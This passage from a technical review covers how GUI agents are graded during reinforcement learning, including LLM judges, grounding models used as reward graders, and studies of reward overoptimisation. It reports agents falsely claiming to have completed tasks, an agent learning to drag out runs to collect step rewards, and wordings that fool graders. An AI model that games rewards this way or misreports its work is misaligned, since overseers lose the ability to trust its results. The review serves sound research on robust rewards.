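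The judges mostly erred by counting failed tasks as successes. They often accepted an agent's false claim that it had completed a task, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. A reward based on a target box avoids this particular error because its calculation doesn't use the agent's claim.

The accurate judges were also too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training can require. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained two open reward models that came closest to the best judges at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. A small grounding model is also cheap to run as a grader because it reads one screenshot and one sentence.

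Plan-RewardBench (Wang, Hu and colleagues, *Aligning Agents via Planning*, April 2026) tests a related skill without screenshots. It has 1,171 pairs of runs in which an agent used text-based tools, and graders pick the better run in each pair. "Planning" here refers to the conduct of a whole task, not to a description of one click. Guessing would score 50%. The best LLM judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% and the best trained reward model 69.2%, so neither approach has a clear advantage.

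No grader did well on every kind of task. GPT-5 scored 84.8% on pairs about refusing unsafe requests but 45.8% on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks, though the planning set has only 73 pairs, so that score is consistent with guessing. Accuracy also fell sharply for inputs above 32,000 tokens, but few inputs can be that long, because the longest single run has fewer than 30,000. Language models labeled the pairs. People checked 291 of them and mostly agreed with one another.

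Some of the errors would be easy to exploit. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly, a tendency that Wang and colleagues call "effort bias". The judges also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. An agent trained against such a judge could raise its score by making tool calls that don't help with the task.

### A judge in place of the target box

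For Apple's iPhone agent, which has no reference actions, two LLM judges do almost all the grading. The frozen grounding model affects the reward only when it can't act on a plan.

Gemini 3.5 Flash judges single steps, marking each as a success, a failure or "overcomplete", which means the agent kept acting after finishing the task. It reads the agent's earlier actions and its own earlier verdicts, so it can penalise an agent that keeps repeating a failed action. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the whole run from the last three screenshots, the list of actions and the step judge's verdicts. Because it reads those verdicts, the two judges may share errors. Duan and colleagues don't report how often either judge agrees with people.

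The rewards for a step are:

- +1 if the judge marks it a success
- 0 if the judge marks it a failure, or if the grounding model can't act on the plan
- −1 for an empty plan or one that runs past the length limit
- −2 for acting after the task is complete

The final reward is +2 if the agent completed the task and declared it complete, and +0.5 if it did everything possible before an unavoidable barrier such as a paywall. The penalty is 0.75 for running out of steps, 1 for falsely claiming completion, and 2 for unreadable output. The penalty for false claims targets an error that many judges miss, but it works only if this judge detects the false claim.

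These values replaced an earlier design that the agent learned to exploit. In that version, each approved step earned 1, completing the task earned 10, and no reward was below 0. A run could last up to 30 steps, and the agent's return was the plain sum of its rewards. An agent that finished a task in eight approved steps got 18, while one that took 25 approved steps without finishing got 25. GRPO compares the totals within a group, so it would reinforce the longer, unfinished run. The agent learned to prolong its runs and collect step rewards instead of finishing.

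The main remedy was to discount the step rewards but not the final one. From any point in a run, the next step's reward counts in full, the one after it counts half, the one after that a quarter, and so on:

return = final reward + r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/4 + …

The step rewards can't add up to more than 2, however long the run continues. An agent that can finish with one more good step gets 1 + 2 = 3. If it instead keeps taking approved steps until it runs out of time, it gets at most 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Without the discount, 20 more approved steps would be worth 19.25, so the new penalties alone would not have removed the incentive to keep going. The final reward isn't discounted because it would otherwise be worth almost nothing to the early steps of a long run.

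Duan and colleagues also replaced GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the return from each screen, and a step's advantage is the actual return minus the prediction. Each step can therefore have its own advantage, whereas their GRPO run gave every step in an attempt the same one. They changed the algorithm, penalties and discount together and didn't test the discount separately, so the argument that the discount fixed the problem rests on arithmetic like that above. Ordinary mistakes still earn 0 under the new design, although an appendix says wrong actions earn a negative reward.

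The table gives success rates in per cent after two passes over the training tasks. GiGPPO is a variant of PPO whose critic also takes as input the most similar screen from another attempt at the same task and the return that followed that screen.

| Planner | UINavBench | iOSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 16.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| PPO, reward only at the end | 21.6 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
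| PPO, step and final rewards | 32.4 | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| GiGPPO, step and final rewards | 28.4 | 9.8 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 32.4 | 39.5 | 60.8 |

AndroidWorld provides the most convincing evidence because a program checks the state of the phone, whereas vision-language models grade the other two benchmarks. A planner that had only learned to get high scores from a judge model would gain nothing on AndroidWorld. Adding step rewards raised success there by 13 points, which is large for 116 tasks.

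On iOSWorld, PPO with step rewards scored below the SFT planner, but only by about three tasks out of 133. This benchmark uses invented apps, and the trained agents sometimes searched for one by name, found a real app with a similar name and tried to install it. One pass with step rewards matched or beat two passes with only the final reward on UINavBench and AndroidWorld. On iOSWorld, one pass scored 6.0% and two passes scored 7.5%, although Duan and colleagues claim that one pass matched or beat two across the benchmarks.

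Training used Apple's own 3-billion-parameter grounding model. It was over 90% accurate on held-out iPhone screenshots but could swipe only in general directions, so Gemini 3.5 Flash handled the swipes. To choose a setup for each benchmark, Duan and colleagues paired the SFT planner with different grounding models. On UINavBench, the planner scored 16.7% with the training setup (Apple's model plus Gemini for swipes) and 14.7% with Gemini alone. On iOSWorld, it scored 4.5% with Gemini alone, 3.0% with Apple's model alone and 1.5% with the training setup.

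These differences are only two to four tasks each, so they are weak evidence of which grounding model is better. For AndroidWorld, the team chose Gemini because it reasoned that Android screens look even less like the small model's training data. The planner therefore made its largest gain with a grounding model that had handled only swipes during the planner's training. But all the comparisons used the SFT planner, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning fitted the planner's wording to the small model.

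## When the grounding model grades wrongly

A grounding model that misreads a plan also grades it wrongly. A plan is good here if a careful person with the same screenshot could use it to find the recorded target. The model can reward a bad plan, which is a false accept, or give a good plan a reward of 0, which is a false reject.

Suppose the car-search page has a large orange "Search" button and several small buttons for saving, sorting and closing. The planner writes "click the button". A person would have to ask which one, but the grounding model clicks the largest, which happens to be the target. The plan gets a reward of 1, which is a false accept. If the page had only one button, the same plan would be good because "the button" could only mean that one.

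Suppose the agent is working in a drawing program, and the planner writes "the mirror icon, third from the left in the top toolbar". The icon is 20 pixels wide on a screen 3,840 pixels across, and the grounding model clicks the icon beside it. The plan describes the correct icon exactly but earns a reward of 0, which is a false reject.

A plan that clearly names the wrong element seldom earns a reward, so most false accepts probably come from vague or partly wrong descriptions of the right element.

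### Errors that weaken the signal and errors that change the lesson

Let q be the chance that a plan is good, t the share of good plans that the grounding model accepts, and f the share of bad plans that it accepts. Then:

expected reward = q t + (1 − q) f = f + (t − f) q

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a planner whose plans are good half the time earns 0.50 on average, and one whose plans are good 70% of the time earns 0.66. On harder screens, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the same two planners earn 0.33 and 0.44. The better planner earns more in both cases, and it always will as long as t is larger than f and both rates are the same for every wording.

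Errors of this kind only make training slower. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to the same spread, so the slowdown depends on how strongly the reward correlates with the quality of the plan. When half the plans are good, the correlation is 0.80 for the first pair of rates and 0.59 for the second. The number of samples needed for training grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so the first pair requires about 1.6 times as many samples as a perfect grader, and the second about 2.9 times as many.

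Errors that depend on the wording are worse because they change what the planner learns. Suppose a planner can write in two styles:

- Short plans, such as "the button". Only 40% are specific enough for their screen. The grounding model accepts 95% of these, but also 70% of the rest, because the target is usually the most prominent button. The average reward is 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.80.
- Full descriptions. Here 90% are good, but long sentences sometimes confuse this grounding model, so it accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The average reward is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.73.

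Training favours the short plans, even though most of them are bad. They will then fail on pages with several similar buttons.

Other preferences are harmless, such as quoting labels because the agent's grounding model reads them better than positions.

Errors that depend only on the screen have a different effect, because GRPO compares plans for the same screen. A tiny icon makes every good plan less likely to succeed, but good plans still earn more reward than bad ones on average. However, many groups then contain no successes. With t = 0.2, f = 0.02 and half the plans good, each plan has an 11% chance of a reward, and all seven plans in a group fail 44% of the time. With t = 0.95, all seven fail about 1% of the time. The planner therefore gets most of its useful practice on screens that the grounding model already handles well.

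Repeating the training data doesn't average these errors out. A grounding model that always gives its most likely answer returns the same point for the same plan and screenshot, so a misread plan gets the same wrong reward on every pass. Only training on new screens and wordings can reduce the error's effect.

### How often grounding models miss

ScreenSpot-Pro gives a rough idea of t on difficult screens. Its 1,581 requests refer to visible elements in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, so a miss there resembles a false reject. It gives no estimate of f, because it doesn't test vague or wrong descriptions.

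GTA1's grounding model found about half of these targets in 2025. The table shows ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy, in per cent, for several systems reported or cited in 2026.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping | 87.9 |
| GroundCascade, a combination of two models | 85.3 |
| Indeed-UI-32B, whole screenshot and then a crop | 82.7 |
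| Indeed-UI-32B, whole screenshot only | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8 |

The top five figures come from *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026), which leads the benchmark's official leaderboard. Its chart of specialist systems does not include the GPT models, and it cites their two scores from elsewhere. *GroundingPI* (2026) gives a similar 93.2% for Astra and is the source of the Qwen3-VL-4B score. The Qwen3.5-9B score comes from *BiGrounder* (2026).

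The last row matters most for Co-EPG, because its planners and graders all belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family. However, its grounding model was trained further on web or phone screens, which are much easier. Qwen2.5-VL-7B finds 88.8% of targets on ScreenSpot-v2, which consists of ordinary phone, desktop and web screens. False rejects should therefore be fairly rare when training Co-EPG but common when training an agent for engineering software.

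A grounding model's accuracy also depends on how it searches the screen. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results in which the same 7-billion-parameter model, OS-Atlas, scores from 31.0% to 49.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro with different search methods. Many recent methods magnify part of the screenshot and query the model again. When Indeed-UI-32B did this, it corrected 184 errors but got 42 clicks wrong that had been right. A crop can cut off the toolbar or panel that identifies the target.

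Phoulady and Phoulady use the distance between the two clicks to flag likely errors. If the clicks lie within 1% of the screen's width and height of each other, GroundCascade accepts the second. Otherwise it calls another model. The final answers were wrong on 9.8% of the 1,191 requests where the clicks agreed and 40.3% of the 390 where they disagreed. A team training a planner could use the same check to leave doubtful grades out of the reward, but on these requests it would miss 117 of the 274 errors.

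Such care takes a lot of compute in training. GroundCascade makes an average of 2.56 model calls per request, so the roughly 144,000 clicks in one Co-EPG run would take about 369,000 calls.

Grounding models have the most trouble with icons. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C²*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model that found 61.6% of the text targets on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 21.7% of the icons. They point out that a model given a full screenshot has to search the whole screen and place an exact point in one step. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), a guided zoom raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons from 14.1% to 40.6% in computer-aided design software and from 27.0% to 56.2% on operating-system screens. Even with the zoom, Qwen3-VL would reject most exact plans for icons in design software if used as the grader.

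### Elements that aren't there

If the plan is to click "the close button" and the page doesn't have one, the grounding model should report that there is nothing to click. According to the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that turns video tutorials into training data for agents, standard grounding models often return a point anyway because they rely on typical layouts. For example, they place a missing close button near the top-right corner.

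This guess usually does no harm to Co-EPG's reward, because a click on an empty corner misses the target box. But if the recorded target is a menu icon in that corner, a plan to click a close button that doesn't exist earns a reward of 1.

Developers can add a separate check that the target element is on the screen. The T2T system requires a model to make this check before it gives coordinates, and re-examines refused cases with a slower run in which the model reasons first. *LookAgain* (2026) gives its grounding agent a "confirm" tool, which the agent can use to report that an instruction doesn't apply to the screen. Such checks reduce false accepts, but a model that refuses too readily will also reject good plans when the target element is hard to see.

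*MEGA-GUI* (2025) therefore measures both errors on the OSWorld-G benchmark, which has 54 requests that can't be carried out on the screen shown and 510 that can. A refusal rate near 50% measured on only 54 requests has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Headline scores can hide the problem. GroundCascade's 88.4% on a refined version of OSWorld-G excludes the 54 requests with no target. If the system clicked somewhere on all 54, it would score 80.0% on the full set.

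### Confident mistakes

A grounding model could also output a confidence estimate, so that a doubtful click counts for less. This only works if the estimate tracks the model's accuracy. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on ScreenSpot-Pro and found that models were far more confident than accurate. This was true of both the probabilities they assigned to their coordinates and the confidence expressed in their text output.

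Their main measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Three existing models scored 0.481, 0.589 and 0.631. The worst, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finds only 26.8% of the targets. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 90%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to state a confidence with every click, and its calibration error was 0.249. The training rewards hits and also confidences close to a target value. The target is 1 for a click at the centre of the element, falls smoothly towards the edges and is 0 outside. It isn't the probability of a hit, because a click just inside the middle of an edge is a hit but has a target of only about 0.14. Some calibration error would therefore remain even if the training worked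 perfectly.

When the reward depended only on how closely the model's confidence matched the target value, the model learned to click in the wrong place and output a confidence of 0. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell to 2.1%.

### Counting only what the plan adds

If a grounding model clicks the orange button even when the plan is blank, "click the button" deserves little credit. One remedy is to compare the result with the plan to the result without it. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, do this for mathematics and programming in a system called TraceLift. A planner writes out its reasoning, and a frozen executor uses that text to write the final answer or program. The executor also attempts the same problem without the planner's text. The reward is:

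reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

- Success is 1 if the executor's answer passes an automatic check, and 0 otherwise.
- Quality is a score from 0 to 1 from a reward model, which learned to tell sound reasoning from reasoning with deliberately inserted errors.
- Uplift is the executor's success rate with the text minus its success rate without it. Han and colleagues estimate each rate from three attempts.

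Suppose the text has a quality of 0.9 and the executor always succeeds with it. If the executor always fails without the text, the uplift is 1 and the reward is 0.95. If the executor always succeeds without it, the uplift is 0 and the reward is 0.5.

The table shows the percentage of test problems that the executor solved. All three planners in each row work with a frozen executor from the same model family.

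| Model and domain | Untrained planner | Rewarded for success only | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 50.49 | 52.28 | 54.89 |
| Llama3.1-8B, code | 25.81 | 32.49 | 34.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 64.74 | 65.88 | 68.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 46.51 | 64.72 | 69.23 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 12.74 | 22.13 | 23.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 71.20 | 71.50 | 72.34 |

TraceLift came first in all six comparisons, beating the success-only reward by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains, since TraceLift's reasoning averaged 136 tokens near the end of training, compared with 166 for the success-only planner.

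The largest gain is less reliable than it appears. About 40% of it comes from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems that makes up about 9% of the mathematics questions. The success-only planner scored 68.7% on SVAMP when Han and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, and 83.7% when they trained the whole model. Training the whole model also reduced TraceLift's overall lead in mathematics from 4.5 points to 1.8.

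Han and colleagues also removed parts of the reward for Qwen2.5-7B on code. When they dropped the uplift and used the reward model's quality score directly, the result fell to 51.6%, slightly below the success-only reward. Text that reads well evidently doesn't always help the executor. Estimating the uplift from five attempts instead of three lowered the result from 54.9% to 53.2%, below even the 53.8% from a single attempt. They suggest that averaging over more attempts weakens the signal. Ordinary variation between training runs seems at least as likely, and it would make the smaller gains in the table uncertain too.

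Subtracting the executor's success rate without a plan doesn't by itself change the advantages in GRPO. GRPO compares plans for the same problem, and this rate is the same for all of them, so the subtraction lowers every reward and the group's mean by the same amount. In TraceLift, the subtraction has an effect only because the quality score multiplies the uplift.

That multiplication has the odd result that harmful text gets a milder penalty if it is badly written. For example, if a text lowers the executor's success rate from 3 in 3 to 1 in 3, the uplift is −0.67. The second term of the reward is then −0.30 if the text's quality is 0.9, but only −0.07 if its quality is 0.2.

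For Co-EPG, simply subtracting the score of a blank plan would change nothing. It might help more to drop screens on which the grounding model hits the target without a plan, much as Xing and colleagues dropped questions that a model could answer without seeing the image. But the planner can still learn from those screens, because a plan for the wrong element would move the click away from the target. Dropping them would reduce the rewards for vague descriptions but also give the planner less practice in choosing elements.

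### Sparing a correct plan when the action fails

The training method in *PACT* keeps GRPO from penalising a correct plan for a wrong action, though in an agent where one model produces both. During training, a program looks for the plan in the last four sentences of the model's reasoning and checks whether three things are true:

- The plan matches the recorded action.
- The model's own action is wrong.
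- The model's own action also departs from its plan.

If all three hold, the program changes any negative advantage on the words of the plan to 0. The action and the rest of the reasoning keep their original advantages. Suppose the model plans to tap a visible "+" button but launches an app instead, and its output has an advantage of −0.8. The words of the plan get 0, while the app launch still gets −0.8. A second training term, which the team calls "action repair", makes the recorded action more likely than the wrong one after the same reasoning.

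The table compares four trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter phone agent and four of a desktop agent. Each row adds one element to the row above, and the figures show completed tasks.

| Training | AndroidWorld (116 tasks) | OSWorld (369 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70 (60.34%) | 151 (40.92%) |
| With repair of wrong actions | 71 (61.21%) | 152 (41.19%) |
| With repair only where the plan was right | 73 (62.93%) | 157 (42.55%) |
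| With protection of the plan as well | 80 (68.97%) | 163 (44.17%) |

Protecting the plan accounts for seven of the ten extra tasks on AndroidWorld and six of the twelve on OSWorld. A difference of ten tasks in 116 could partly be luck, especially as there is only one trained model per version. Still, the four versions finished in the same order on both benchmarks. Training took only about 2% longer.

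The gain almost disappears on recorded steps. On 8,444 AndroidControl steps, the full method made 78 fewer errors than GRPO alone in the high-level setting and 26 more errors in the low-level setting. An agent can therefore improve on live tasks while matching recordings about as often as before.

The check on the plan wouldn't work for Co-EPG. For a tap, the program compares the coordinates in the plan with the recorded ones, but Co-EPG's planner leaves the coordinates to a separate grounding model.

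But the same idea could correct one fault in Co-EPG. When the click lands in the target box and only the value or action type is wrong, the reward calculation has already shown that the plan worked. Training could then penalise only the error, such as typing "25" instead of "50", and not the plan.

When the grounding model misses a target, you can't tell from that miss alone whether the plan or the click was at fault. If a second grounding model finds the target from the same plan, the first one probably made the mistake.

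### Co-EPG's panel of three

Zhao and colleagues use three grounding models as graders. One is Co-EPG's own, which the finished agent uses, and the others are the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Each model turns the plan into a click, and the plan's reward is a weighted sum of the hits:

r_plan = w₁ hit₁ + w₂ hit₂ + w₃ hit₃

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a plan from which two of the three models find the target earns 0.67. (Averaging several graders is also a common defence for ordinary reward models.)

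Averaging three grounding models' grades equally makes the reward less erratic, though it doesn't remove the errors. Suppose each model accepts 80% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, half the plans are good, and the models' errors are independent. Good plans still receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.1, but the correlation between reward and plan quality rises from 0.70 with a single model to 0.86 with three.

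The real improvement is probably smaller, because all three models come from the same family and are likely to share some errors. The panel should help most with tiny icons, since a larger model may find a target that a smaller one misses. It should help least with an instruction like "click the button", because all three may well click the same large orange button.

Zhao and colleagues tested the panel on the 7-billion-parameter web planner in round 3. The table gives the average step success rate in per cent.

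| Grader during GRPO | Score |
|---|---|
| Co-EPG's own grounding model only | 56.50 |
| Three models, plain average | 57.01 |
| Three models, fixed prior weights | 57.67 |
| Three models, prior weights and confidence | 58.41 |

In the same round, the planner scored 56.5% after SFT and before GRPO. The single grounding model may therefore have added nothing. If so, the simplest form of the method didn't work here, and the whole gain in that round depended on the panel.

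The published results don't settle this, because Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the single grader replaced the panel in all three rounds or only in the last. If it replaced the panel only in the last round, GRPO started at 56.5% and ended at 56.50%, a gain of zero. If it replaced the panel in all three, the earlier rounds would have produced different planners and different training data. GRPO could then have started the third round from a lower score and raised it to 56.50%, matching the other figure by coincidence.

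Noise makes it even harder to tell, because the differences in the table (0.51, 0.66 and 0.74 points) are about as large as each score's sampling error. Zhao and colleagues also report that training with a single grader was less stable, so another run might have ended somewhat higher or lower.

It's also unclear whether the improvement came from combining graders. The panel adds two much larger models, and the table has no run in which the 72-billion-parameter model graded alone. If such a run reached 58%, that would suggest using a stronger grader, and the averaging would hardly matter.

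### Weights that work backwards

The full method calculates the weight of each grounding model j as follows:

w_j = exp(σ_j c_j) / Σ_n exp(σ_n c_n)

Here σ_j is a fixed prior, and c_j is the average log-probability the model assigned to its coordinate tokens. Zhao and colleagues set the prior to 1 for each general model and 2 for Co-EPG's own. They gave their own model more weight because the finished agent depends on it.

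The printed formula does the opposite. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and neither is c_j. Multiplying a negative number by a larger prior makes it more negative, which lowers the weight. If all three models have c = −0.1, the calculation is:

- each general model: exp(−0.1) = 0.905, for a weight of 0.34
- Co-EPG's own model: exp(−0.2) = 0.819, for a weight of 0.31

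Less confidence makes the reversal stronger. At c = −1 for all three models, the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, with the smallest going to Co-EPG's own model. When the models are equally confident, its own model never gets more than a third of the total weight.

The code may differ from the printed formula. If c_j were the probability itself (about 0.9 in the first example) instead of its logarithm, the weights would be 0.22, 0.22 and 0.55, which would fit the stated purpose.

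Even with the sign corrected, c_j is a doubtful measure of confidence. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 neighbouring points that differ only in the last digit of each coordinate. If all of them lie inside the target field, which is 200 pixels wide and 40 high, the click is certain to succeed. Yet if the two coordinates have six digits in total and each digit is one token, c_j is about −0.77, which corresponds to an average probability of only 46% per digit. Zhang and colleagues avoided token probabilities for this sort of reason and trained their model to state its confidence in words.

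The formula also makes the ablation hard to interpret. If the models were as overconfident as those Zhang and colleagues tested, their c_j values would be close to 0 and the printed weights would be close to one third each. The full method would then be almost the same as the plain average, yet it scored 1.4 points higher.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the prior for their own model. The planner scored 57.3% with a prior of 1, 57.9% with 1.5, 58.4% with 2 and 58.0% with 3. They take the rise as a sign that their model should have more influence. But with c = −0.1, raising the prior from 1 to 3 in the paper's formula lowers that model's weight, and only from 0.33 to 0.29. Such a small change is unlikely to move the score by a full point, so either the code uses a different formula or much of the variation is noise.

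## Training a policy hard against a learned grader

Suppose a grounding model wrongly accepts one plan in a thousand. These errors barely affect its measured accuracy, but they can still determine what a planner learns. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many different outputs, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the policy produces a wording that the grader wrongly accepts, training makes that wording more common, which gives later updates more chances to reinforce it.

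A simplified calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose ordinary plans earn a reward 60% of the time, and one plan in a thousand uses an odd wording that a fixed grader always accepts, whatever the plan describes. If each round of training changed the frequency of a wording in proportion to its average reward, the odds of the odd wording would grow by a factor of about 1.67 per round. After 14 rounds, more than half of all plans would use it, and most rewards would be given for the wording regardless of the plan's content.

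GRPO doesn't follow this exact rule, but it changes the policy in the same direction, most strongly on difficult screens. If six plans in a group of seven fail and the grader wrongly accepts the seventh, that plan gets an advantage of +2.45. Even a rare wording that the grader wrongly accepts can be reinforced, because Co-EPG's planner writes about 144,000 plans in a training run, and a wording with a one-in-10,000 chance would appear about 14 times. But training can't reinforce a wording that the policy never produces, so a grader can have serious faults that do no harm in a particular run.

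The result is overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the grader's score while true quality stalls or falls.

### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, their paper, uses an existing classification of the ways this can happen, and two of them matter most here.

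In regressional Goodhart, the score equals true quality plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so quality never falls as the score rises.

In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks quality on ordinary outputs but not on unusual ones. For example, a reward model may have learned from its training examples that longer answers are better. Training a policy against it then lengthens the answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues expect this type to cause most of the actual declines in quality.

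Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a hackable reward. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the average total reward of a policy π under the true reward and under the grader's. The pair is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

So the grader scores one policy higher although the other is better. The planner's two writing styles from the earlier example fit this definition, because the short plans earned more reward than the full descriptions even though far fewer of the short plans were good.

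Almost every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, the proxy never ranks a worse list above a better one. If the robot can also act at random, the pair of rewards becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both measures. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth an average of 1.5 to the owner but scores only 0.5 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

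Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them is constant. This strict condition applies to language models, which choose their words by probabilities. But two rewards count as hackable if any change of policy would raise one and lower the other, even if training would never lead to that change. A grounding model that misread a single sentence could therefore make the reward hackable.

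A later definition is more useful for judging a real system. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition to say that the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. For a planner, the base policy could be the model after SFT. The proxy would then be hackable if enough GRPO left the model worse on the true reward than it started, which an experiment can at least approximately test.

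### The curve that Gao and colleagues found

Detecting overoptimisation requires measuring true quality repeatedly during training, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

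The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. Roughly speaking, α measures how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the grader becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. (The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

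The peak is where the slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1

Gao and colleagues show α and β only in charts, so the values here are illustrative. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at log d = 1.5, or d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20. Its value there is βd, or 0.90.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 0.90 |
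| 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −0.62 |

For any α and β, the formula returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times the distance at which it peaks. At that point the policy is no better than before training, and beyond it the policy is worse.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so cutting β from 0.20 to 0.16 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 70 and raises it from 0.90 to 1.34. More training data for the grader also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the small models did little better than guessing. A larger policy didn't overoptimise more. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, but comparing only two sizes is weak evidence.

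A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, so it doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' case for a KL penalty in GUI agents. Stopping early is also useful when nobody can see where the gold score peaks.

These 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and treated a gold model's scores as correct, even when they were wrong. Gao and colleagues doubted that the curve would hold for policies that could deliberately manipulate a grader, which theirs could not do.

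Later work has mostly extended the curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. They measured quality using GPT-4's verdicts.

The missing piece was how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows like:

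√(min(log M, K))

A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and gives no information about any others. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, and no use of the labels can gain more than that. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. A KL budget much above log M gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

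They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and graders of up to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation in peak quality across amounts of data, although a plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest grader. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training a new one, so the result still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning. The graders also learned from comparisons, whereas a grounding model learns from labelled boxes, so the same law may not hold for it.

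### What several graders can and can't prevent

If each grader has its own false accepts, a policy should find it harder to satisfy several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways:

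- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores

In one set of tests, the policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and the ensemble picked the best. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty eliminated overoptimisation. Taking the mean score did so only when the training labels were clean. When the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters, the policy overoptimised against the mean.

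Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it without a KL penalty. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2023 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Some reward hacking remains because an ensemble can't flag an error that all of its members make.

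The choice between the mean and the lowest score matters for Co-EPG, which takes a weighted mean of its grounding models' scores. Suppose only one of three equally weighted models wrongly accepts a plan, and the other six plans in the group get 0. The plan's reward is 0.33, but GRPO rescales it to an advantage of +2.45, the same as it would for a reward of 1. With the lowest score, all seven rewards would be 0 and the group would not affect training.

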